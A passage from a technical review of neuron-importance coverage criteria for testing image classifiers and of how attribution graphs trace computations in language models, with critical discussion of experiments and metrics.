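Suppose an abstract path contains neurons 1 and 2 in some layer. One test's path has neurons 1 and 3 there, and another's has 2 and 4. The two tests share no critical neurons in that layer, but both overlap with the abstract path by 1/3 and so cover the same bucket. Conversely, in a wide layer, two nearly identical paths with overlaps of 0.398 and 0.402 cover different buckets.

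Full coverage would also require tests at every degree of similarity, from almost no overlap to a perfect match. For an image to fall in one of the lowest buckets, the network would have to classify it as a cat while relying on almost none of the neurons it usually relies on for cats. Such images may be valuable tests or may not exist, and the score doesn't show which.

Xie and colleagues used buckets, as surprise coverage had already done, because there are too many possible paths to list. This makes the comparison with path coverage in programs loose. A tester can read an uncovered program path as a list of conditions to satisfy, but an uncovered SNPC item is a statement such as "no test predicted to be a cat has an overlap between 0.305 and 0.31 with the second cat path in layer 3".

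Later methods have kept parts of this design. *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems* (Shi, Yin and Shi, 2025) turns critical decision paths into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. According to the survey, it measures how far the transition probabilities for the tests diverge from those for the training data, and again counts buckets of that difference. *DeepCNP* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses paths to generate tests. It builds decision paths from the distribution of neuron outputs on the training data and alters images until they align with a chosen path. Liu and colleagues claim to test all of a network's decision paths, but this includes only the paths built from its training data.

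### Masking the paths

A path is only useful for coverage if the network relies on the neurons it contains. Xie and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to zero, which they call masking. They masked the critical decision path of each training image and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Then they masked all the other neurons instead. If a path captures the decision, masking it should change the prediction, while masking the other neurons should not.

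They used five classifiers. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet classifies house numbers in street photographs from the SVHN dataset. VGG16 is a larger network that they trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on ten classes of ImageNet. The table gives the results for α = 0.8.

| Network and data | Neurons on the path | Predictions changed by masking the path | Predictions changed by masking the rest |
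|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, masking about an eighth of the neurons changed every prediction, while masking the rest changed almost none. But many of the rest were probably already at zero for the image in question, so masking them would have had no effect.

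On the ImageNet classes, the paths were much less selective, holding 41.1% of the neurons at α = 0.7 and 98.8% at α = 1. Even at α = 0.9, where they held 65.9%, masking the remaining third still changed 13.2% of predictions. When paths contain nearly every neuron, they also stop distinguishing between classes. At α = 1, the average overlap was 99.9% for two images of the same class and 97.9% for two images of different classes. These were the largest images in the study and the network was the least accurate, at 76.81%, so the method may work less well on harder tasks.

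*NPC* reports no control that masks random sets of the same size. Zeroing 13% of the neurons in every layer at once might damage a network regardless of which neurons are chosen. The 100% figures are some evidence against this explanation, because a network whose predictions had become random across ten classes would still give its original answer about 10% of the time. The change in every prediction suggests that the masking removed evidence for the predicted class in particular. A random control, preferably restricted to active neurons, would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

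A second experiment, which comes closest to a control, divided each path into fifths by relevance and masked one fifth at a time, so the masked sets within a path were equal in size.

| Network and data | Most relevant fifth masked | Least relevant fifth masked |
|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 100.0% | 16.0% |
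| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 73.2% | 6.2% |

The most relevant neurons mattered more in all five networks, so the LRP ranking is informative about what the network uses. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the top fifth of the path was only about 3.6% of each layer's neurons on average. In SADL-2, masking the top fifth changed few predictions, while masking the whole path changed all of them, which suggests that the rest of the path can compensate. In SADL-1, masking the top fifth changed slightly more predictions than masking the whole path, so the damage doesn't simply grow with the number of relevant neurons removed.

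Xie and colleagues also masked the abstract paths, which use the same neurons for every image in a cluster. In SADL-2, with seven clusters per class and β at 0.9, an abstract path held 5.4% of the neurons. Masking it changed 98.2% of predictions, while masking the other 94.6% of neurons changed only 1.6%. Clustering mattered for paths this narrow. In AlexNet at β = 0.9, masking the abstract path changed 50.9% of predictions with one cluster per class and 90.5% with seven, while the path's width grew from 5.7% to 8.0%.

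The low figures for masking the neurons outside a path have another possible explanation. An abstract path consists of neurons that supported one class, so a network reduced to those neurons might predict that class for any image. It would then pass this test even if it no longer made decisions the way the full network does. Running dog images through a network reduced to a cat path would show whether this happens. If it labelled them all as cats, the path would contain the neurons that support "cat" but not those that distinguish cats from dogs.

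Xie and colleagues also used the masking results to choose α, β and the number of clusters, k. They looked for values that made the paths narrow while masking them still had a large effect and masking the rest had little. They tuned these values on the training data and report a similar trend for individual paths on test data. The chosen values differed between networks, with α between 0.7 and 0.9, β between 0.6 and 0.9, and four or seven clusters, so a tester has to repeat the tuning for each new network.

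### Running time

The next table gives the time in seconds to score 1,000 test images. Surprise coverage is the version based on distances between activations.

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | Importance-driven coverage | Surprise coverage | SNPC | ANPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 0.7 | 1.1 | 59.8 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 166.2 | 47.3 | 39.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 135.5 |
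| AlexNet, SVHN | 1.1 | 1.2 | 136.0 | 29.5 | 57.0 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 30.5 | 13.2 | 173.3 | 119.8 | 203.2 |

SNPC took 8 to 58 times as long as importance-driven coverage, partly because each test has its own path and so needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Extracting the paths took 29% to 50% of SNPC's time, and comparing them with the abstract paths presumably took most of the rest. Scoring a test suite is still practical, at about a tenth of a second per image for VGG16.

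These times exclude the one-time work for each network, which includes extracting a path for every training image. Extraction took 35.1 seconds per 1,000 images for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, so the 50,000 training images would take about half an hour at that rate. The ImageNet version took 59.7 seconds per 1,000, so a million images would take nearly 17 hours, before any clustering. Testers would have to repeat this work after retraining the network, since new weights change the relevances and therefore the paths.

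## Whether importance-based criteria track failures

Computing relevance for every test is worth the time only if a higher score means a better test suite. To test this, researchers usually check whether the score rises when a suite contains more images the network gets wrong. Path coverage does better than importance-driven coverage (IDC) in published results, but most of those results come from the criteria's own developers.

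### What a fair comparison needs

Test suites must be the same size for a fair comparison of their coverage, because adding almost any images raises it. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with k-multisection coverage on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A suite of 5,000 ordinary images scored 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised the score to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the increase from adversarial images is not evidence that the criterion is sensitive to errors.

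In their main study, Chen and colleagues fixed the size of each test suite at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. For each of nine combinations of dataset and network, they built 500 suites of each size that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. Five criteria that count neurons or ranges of activation generally lacked even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial or misclassified inputs. One version of surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation on more than half of the combinations.

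The study did not include IDC, neuron path coverage (NPC) or causal coverage (CC), but it gives some reason to expect NPC to track failures better than IDC does. Both NPC scores, SNPC and ANPC, measure similarity to the training data, as surprise coverage does. IDC counts the states that a group of neurons has reached, which is closer to what the five weaker criteria do.

The errors should also include natural ones, where the network misclassifies ordinary images. Aghababaeyan (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, objects that researchers have validated coverage criteria largely on adversarial inputs, which are mostly unrealistic and test robustness instead of accuracy.

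Networks tend to misclassify unusual images, so a suite with more natural errors is probably also more varied. To separate the effects of errors and variety, researchers could build a control suite that replaces the errors with equally unusual images the network classifies correctly. If coverage rises as much in the control suite, the criterion is measuring variety.

Finally, a comparison should count distinct faults. Suppose one suite contains 60 failing images, all of them fours that the network classifies as nines, and another contains 12 failing images with 12 different causes. Developers would learn much more about what to fix from the second suite, even though it has fewer failures.

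It is difficult to decide which failures share a cause. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that there is no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks. They suggest using mutants instead, which are versions of the network with a deliberate mistake, such as a badly chosen training setting. A test suite "kills" a mutant if its tests can distinguish the mutant from the original network. Because the mistake in each mutant is known, researchers can count how many different faults a suite detects.

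### Suites with more misclassified images

*NPC* comes closer to these conditions than the DeepImportance experiments, which enlarged the original test set. Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of them with errors, so every suite had the same size. One version used natural errors, and the other used adversarial images from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. The researchers repeated this five times on each of five networks and averaged the results.

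In most cases, SNPC and ANPC rose as the share of errors grew. IDC rose less steadily. Its curve was irregular for at least four of the ten combinations of network and error type: natural errors on AlexNet, and adversarial images on AlexNet, SADL-2 and the ImageNet version of VGG16. With adversarial images on AlexNet, most criteria behaved irregularly, but SNPC still increased.

Criteria that ignore importance also tracked natural errors fairly well. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 and k-multisection coverage both rose with the number of natural errors, and most criteria showed a similar trend on the two VGG16 networks. With adversarial images, k-multisection coverage fell on three of the five networks. The advantage of the path-based scores was therefore clearer for adversarial images than for natural errors.

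The results do not show how large any of these effects were. For each criterion, Xie and colleagues divided the change in coverage by the difference between its largest and smallest change:

normalised change = (coverage of the suite − coverage of the starting suite) / (largest change − smallest change)

A score that rises from 30.0% to 30.1% therefore has as tall a curve as one that rises from 30% to 60%. The comparison shows whether a score rises steadily, but not whether a tester would notice the rise among the ordinary differences between suites.

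Natural errors were also scarce. SADL-1 has 99.1% accuracy, so it misclassifies only about 90 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, fewer than the 100 needed for a suite with 10% errors. Either some images appeared twice or the suite had too few errors, and the five repetitions must have used nearly the same ones.

Xie and colleagues did not control for unusual images either. A misclassified image is likely to have a path unlike the typical paths of its predicted class, so it will probably reach SNPC buckets that ordinary images leave empty. An odd-looking image that the network classifies correctly might do the same.

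### Balance of predictions

The second comparison in *NPC* asks whether coverage rises when a suite's predictions are spread more evenly across the classes. It uses a measure from Harel-Canada and colleagues called output impartiality. If p_k is the share of tests that the network assigns to class k, and there are C classes, then

impartiality = −Σ p_k log p_k / log C

Xie and colleagues print a different constant in the denominator, which doesn't affect the correlations. With ten classes, a suite scores 1 if its predictions are spread evenly across all of them, 0.30 if they are split equally between two, and 0 if they all fall in one.

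The researchers started with suites of 100 and 500 images and perturbed every image with attacks that also encourage varied activations. By varying the attack settings, they produced 48 to 171 new suites per network, each the same size as its starting suite. The table shows the correlation between coverage and impartiality, first for suites of 100 images, then for suites of 500.

| Network | k-multisection coverage | IDC | ANPC | SNPC |
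|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | −0.26 / 0.64 | −0.36 / −0.71 | −0.24 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.87 |
| SADL-2 | −0.03 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | −0.35 / 0.41 | 0.05 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.14 | −0.06 / 0.82 |
| AlexNet | −0.46 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Average | −0.27 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.87 |

SNPC had the highest average correlation on suites of both 100 and 500 images. ANPC did no better than IDC on suites of 100 images. The four values Xie and colleagues report for ANPC at that size average 0.303, not the 0.601 they state. On suites of 500 images, k-multisection coverage, which ignores importance, had a higher average than either IDC or ANPC. IDC's correlation with the balance of predictions depended heavily on the network, ranging from −0.71 on SADL-1 to 0.93 on AlexNet.

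SNPC correlates highly with impartiality partly because its formula limits the score of a suite whose predictions fall in only a few classes. Testers can also calculate impartiality directly from the predictions, without measuring coverage. A perfectly balanced suite may contain no errors, so this experiment provides little evidence about finding faults.

The settings may have put IDC at a disadvantage. Xie and colleagues used the 12 most important neurons in the penultimate layer, which gives at least 4,096 combinations, so a suite of 100 images could cover at most 2.4% of them. They tuned NPC's settings separately for each network but used one setting for IDC. Repeating the comparison with six neurons would show how much of the gap comes from using 12.

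### Causal coverage and backdoors

CC was tested on diverse real-world images, adversarial images and backdoored inputs. In *DL_CC*, the criterion's code repository, ZhenlanJi reports that CC outperformed earlier criteria under various settings, but does not state by how much. The repository reuses code from *DeepGauge* and surprise adequacy, which suggests that the comparison included criteria that do not measure importance.

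A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. For example, the attacker might add a small yellow square to some of the training images and label them all "truck". The network then works normally on ordinary images but classifies any image with the square as a truck. Backdoors make good test cases for a coverage criterion because researchers know the cause of the fault and which inputs trigger it.

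If CC rises when a suite includes images with the square, it has detected something new in the network's behaviour. But the square changes the activations even without a backdoor, so the same images should also be run through a network that has none. Only the additional rise in the backdoored network would reflect the planted rule.

Testers also don't normally have the trigger. A more demanding experiment would give testers a backdoored network and ordinary images, and measure whether generating tests to raise CC finds the trigger sooner than other methods of generating tests.

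Independent evidence on all three criteria is scarce. For IDC, the closest is the comparison in *NPC*, but that paper promotes a competing criterion, and its researchers had to reimplement IDC in a different software library. Kim and colleagues write that "IDC" correlates strongly with fault detection, but they mean a different criterion, which Guo and colleagues call input distribution coverage. It divides up the space of possible inputs and does not involve neurons.

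### Why adversarial images are weak evidence

An attack that changes the prediction also changes many activations, so a coverage score can rise whether or not the criterion captures how the network makes decisions.

Researchers can measure this effect with images that an attack has altered without changing the prediction. Suppose a suite of 1,000 ordinary images reaches 30% coverage. Replacing 100 of them with successful adversarial images raises coverage to 34%, while replacing the same 100 with equally perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly raises it to 33.5%. Then 3.5 of the 4 points gained would appear even without any misclassifications.

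*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* used images of this kind to compare its own criterion, neural coverage (NLC), with earlier ones. According to Kim and colleagues, the study's researchers altered 1,000 test images with two attacks without changing the predictions. They argued that a good criterion should score these images lower than the full set of 10,000 ordinary test images, and only NLC did. They concluded that the other criteria responded to how different the altered images were rather than to their ability to reveal faults.

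Kim and colleagues reply that altered images can be useful tests even when the network classifies them correctly, because the attack moves them closer to a decision boundary, where a later version of the network might misclassify them. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the ordinary test images killed 44 of 101 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result suggests that they have some value as tests.

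Higher coverage for harmless perturbations is therefore not necessarily a flaw, but it means that a rise in coverage on adversarial images cannot show that a criterion detects wrong decisions. Chen and colleagues add that conclusions can depend on the attack and the dataset, and they recommend testing with more than the one-step FGSM attack and simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Formal properties of a coverage score

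Some requirements can be checked without any faults. The review by Kim and colleagues sets out three properties that a coverage criterion should have. It should be monotone, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score. If a suite X is contained in a suite Y, then

f(X) ≤ f(Y)

The score should also not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum so that developers can set a target and decide when to stop testing.

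NLC lacks these properties. For each layer it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons, which measures how far their activations vary together, and averages the absolute values:

NLC of a layer with m neurons = Σ |cov(i, j)| / m², summed over all pairs i, j

The pairs include each neuron with itself, so for a single neuron the score is the variance of its activation. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 give a score of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one.

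NLC's developers dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the activations of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if they come last, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, and the lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below on ImageNet. NLC also has no upper limit, so a target such as 80% has no meaning.

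IDC has all three properties. Adding a test never lowers the score, because the test either reaches a new combination of clusters or leaves the score unchanged. The order of the tests does not affect which combinations the suite reaches. The score cannot exceed 100% because the total number of combinations is fixed. These properties hold only while the neuron ranking and the clusters stay fixed, so scores from before and after retraining are not directly comparable.

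SNPC and ANPC have the same properties because they count buckets in the same way. They also avoid a problem that Kim and colleagues found in NLC, where the last layer contributed over 89% of the total. SNPC gives every layer the same number of buckets, so in a five-layer network no layer can contribute more than 20 points out of 100.

Weighted feature coverage is bounded and doesn't depend on order, but its threshold ε is a share of the tests, so the score can fall when testers add more. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a suite of 50 tests puts 30 in a feature's first interval, 19 in its second and 1 in its third. The third interval has 2% of the tests, so all three count as covered. If the tester adds 100 tests that all fall in the first interval, the third interval's share drops to 0.67% and it no longer counts. If the feature has a weight of 0.8, the score falls by 26.7 percentage points.

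A tester could then raise the score by deleting the 100 new tests. If the criterion required at least one test in each interval instead of a minimum share, adding tests could never lower the score. Testers who want stronger evidence could require five tests per interval without losing this property.

Criteria based on statistical relations carry a similar risk. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.3 across 50 tests, which is significant at the 5% level. If 100 more tests show no correlation and have the same averages and variances, the overall correlation drops to 0.1 and is no longer significant. A criterion that recalculates its relations from the whole suite would lose this one. Keeping every relation once it is found would prevent this, but the score could then depend on how testers divide the suite into batches.

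These properties make a score easier to interpret, but they don't make it informative about faults. For example, the number of tests divided by 1,000 and capped at 1 is monotone, independent of order and bounded, but it measures only the size of the suite.

Formal relations between criteria don't show whether they track failures either. One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For instance, full IDC coverage with 12 neurons implies full coverage with the six most important of them. Kim and colleagues expect that for most pairs of neural network criteria, neither subsumes the other, and they note that a stricter criterion is not guaranteed to find more faults.

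### Coverage as a record of what tests exercised

Defenders of coverage can reply that it was never meant to predict failures. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes. Kim and colleagues argue that, similarly, a neural network test suite containing only edge cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves most normal behaviour untested. They therefore reject the assumption that a set of adversarial images should score higher than an ordinary test set.

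The reply is sound, but it also weakens some of the evidence for importance-based criteria. If coverage need not rise with the share of errors, then the steady rise of SNPC and ANPC in the *NPC* experiment doesn't show that they are good criteria.

Coverage cannot be entirely separate from faults either. Kim and colleagues write that its main purpose is to make sure a test set can detect all or most of the faults that might otherwise appear in use. Testers would have no reason to cover items that had no connection to faults. Evaluations of a coverage criterion should therefore check whether working towards higher coverage leads testers to faults they would otherwise miss.

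An experiment could test whether measuring importance helps to select tests that kill more mutants. Researchers would select 500 tests from a large pool in each of three ways: to maximise IDC or SNPC, to maximise the variety of the images, and at random. They would then count the mutants that each selection kills. If the coverage-based selection killed no more than the variety-based one, measuring importance would have added nothing to this task.

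Without such evidence, the scores can still help testers find gaps. Testers can break SNPC down by predicted class and layer. A tester might see that images classified as trucks reach far fewer buckets than those classified as cats, and then collect more varied pictures of trucks.

IDC's missing combinations have no readable meaning, so IDC is better suited to removing redundant tests. If 10,000 tests reach 2,000 combinations, a tester can keep one test for each combination and get the same score with a fifth of the suite. This saves time whenever the tests are rerun, but some of the 8,000 discarded tests may be ones that fail. Two images can share a combination even if the network classifies only one of them correctly.

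## How attribution graphs are built for language models

The critical decision paths in *NPC* are lists of important neurons without the connections between them. An attribution graph includes connections, so it is closer to a path in the ordinary sense. For one prompt, it records which components of a language model were active and how much each added to later components and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

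A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. To compute these scores, a transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (its embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Nothing in this sum is overwritten, so a component in layer 3 can feed directly into one in layer 15. A transformer therefore has many more routes from input to output than a network in which each layer feeds only the next.

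### From neurons to features

A path made of neurons would be hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that each represent one concept, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with *grab it*".

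A sparse autoencoder learns features by rebuilding an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It shows what the vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP block and reproduces the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

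a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over the layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the true MLP output y^ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

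The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. In example graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

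But the shorter path may be less accurate. The separate transcoders also revealed Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version hides. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it. The number of steps in a graph therefore depends partly on the transcoder's design.

### A substitute model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder gives a complete substitute for the model, but errors build up from layer to layer. The best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

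To study a particular prompt, they build a closer substitute, called the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder features.
3. Hold the attention patterns (the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens) and the denominators in the normalisation layers at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

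The substitute now reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the two compute the output in the same way, because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Even a transcoder that captured nothing would give an exact match, since the error nodes would supply everything it missed.

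Step 3 leaves the features' activation functions as the only nonlinear operations, so the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

### Edges and total influence

The graph has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each token position, each error node, and the most likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s times a connection strength:

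edge(s→t) = a_s × Σ (W_dec,s^ℓ)ᵀ J^(ℓ→t) W_enc,t, summed over the layers from s up to the one before t

W_dec,s^ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t contains the weights t uses to read the residual stream. J is the linear map that carries W_dec,s^ℓ to the layer and position of t, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads with fixed patterns. One backward pass from t gives the edges from all earlier nodes. This gradient-times-activation calculation between features is exact in the substitute model because everything between the two features is linear.

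An edge measures only a direct effect. To find a node's total influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target. If A is the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target, A² contains the influence along routes of two steps, A³ along routes of three steps, and so on. The sum over all routes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

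where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a graph has a token E, a feature F and an output O. F receives 2 from E, its only source. O receives 3 from F and −1 from E. The shares are:

| Target | From E | From F | From O |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The only two-step route goes from E through F to O and contributes 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. No route has three steps, so A³ is zero. In B, F's influence on O is 0.75 and E's is 1, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.75 passes through F.

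Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. The edge from E to O is negative, but it adds to E's influence as if it supported the output. If one feature adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, each gets an influence of 0.5, although their effects cancel.

### Error nodes and pruning

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced back to the prompt. Two scores measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the tokens to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

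Suppose an error node now supplies a quarter of F's input and E supplies the rest. The error node's influence on O is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, so the replacement score is 0.81. The completeness score is the weighted average of F's score of 0.75, with a weight of 0.75, and O's score of 1, with a weight of 1, which is 0.89.

The gap between the scores widens on longer routes. If every node gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 regardless of route length, but a five-step route retains only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its influence. With long enough routes, a graph can account for nearly all of the input at each step but trace little of the output back to the prompt.

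In an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. It compares JumpReLU with two rules that fix the number of active features per token. One keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer. The other scales each activation by the size of the vectors the feature writes, then keeps the 360 strongest across all layers.

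| Rule for active features | Active per token | Variance not reconstructed | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 strongest in all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best rule, 38% of the influence on the output involved error nodes. The scores also depend on how many features are active. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which offer more routes for influence.

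A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest until these hold 80% of the total, then do the same with the remaining edges up to 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable, and the choice matters a great deal. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the node threshold had these effects:

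| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in this measure of completeness. The graph of the same computation can have 27 or 236 nodes, depending on a setting that has no natural value.

### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By their own judgment, the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their published cases from these successes.

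One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After the researchers grouped similar features by hand, the graph showed a route from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin", and a shortcut that bypassed Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step of identifying the state therefore affects the answer. In a study of rhyming poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

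More recently, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's February 2026 system card. Researchers outside the company work mainly with smaller open models. Anthropic has released a library for finding circuits in these models, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

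### Tests by intervention

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so only interventions on the original model can confirm it. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned, so influence is a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

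The agreement between the two models weakens over successive layers. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but already differed noticeably in size. The differences grew with each further layer, so a long path in a graph is less trustworthy than any one of its edges. Larger transcoders, despite their better reconstructions, did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

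Several choices also made the tests easier to pass. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed and held the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. This nearly guarantees the direct effects, so the experiments really test only the indirect ones. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often did not change the answer, so they had to use negative values.

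Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a harder test, in which attention could respond to the intervention. They worked with Gemma-2-2B, whose graphs for short factual prompts contain 600 to 5,000 features and take an experienced person about two hours to read. Their method automatically groups the features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, they then suppressed the features for the prompt's own state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

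With the automatic groups, the answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 states. Groups made by hand for the Dallas graph worked for 38, and random features worked for none. Features chosen only for their high influence worked for at most 6, even when their combined influence exceeded that of the automatic groups. The researchers inflated the success rates by searching for the best strength and combination of groups in each case, but they also searched for the best strength for the controls. High influence alone does not identify the features that carry a particular step. Some influential features may be needed for any question about capitals, whatever the state.

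Language models can also group the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that a simple procedure produced useful labels in tests with one model and 15 reference graphs. The procedure ignores each feature's layer and position and the flow between features, so it groups features by what they respond to, not by which path they are on.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how the model forms its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the attention heads selected that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on that option,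 but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct.

In both cases the graph leaves out the step that determined the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this makes the graphs "essentially useless". A head's attention depends on both the position it reads from and the position it writes to. Explaining it therefore means scoring pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

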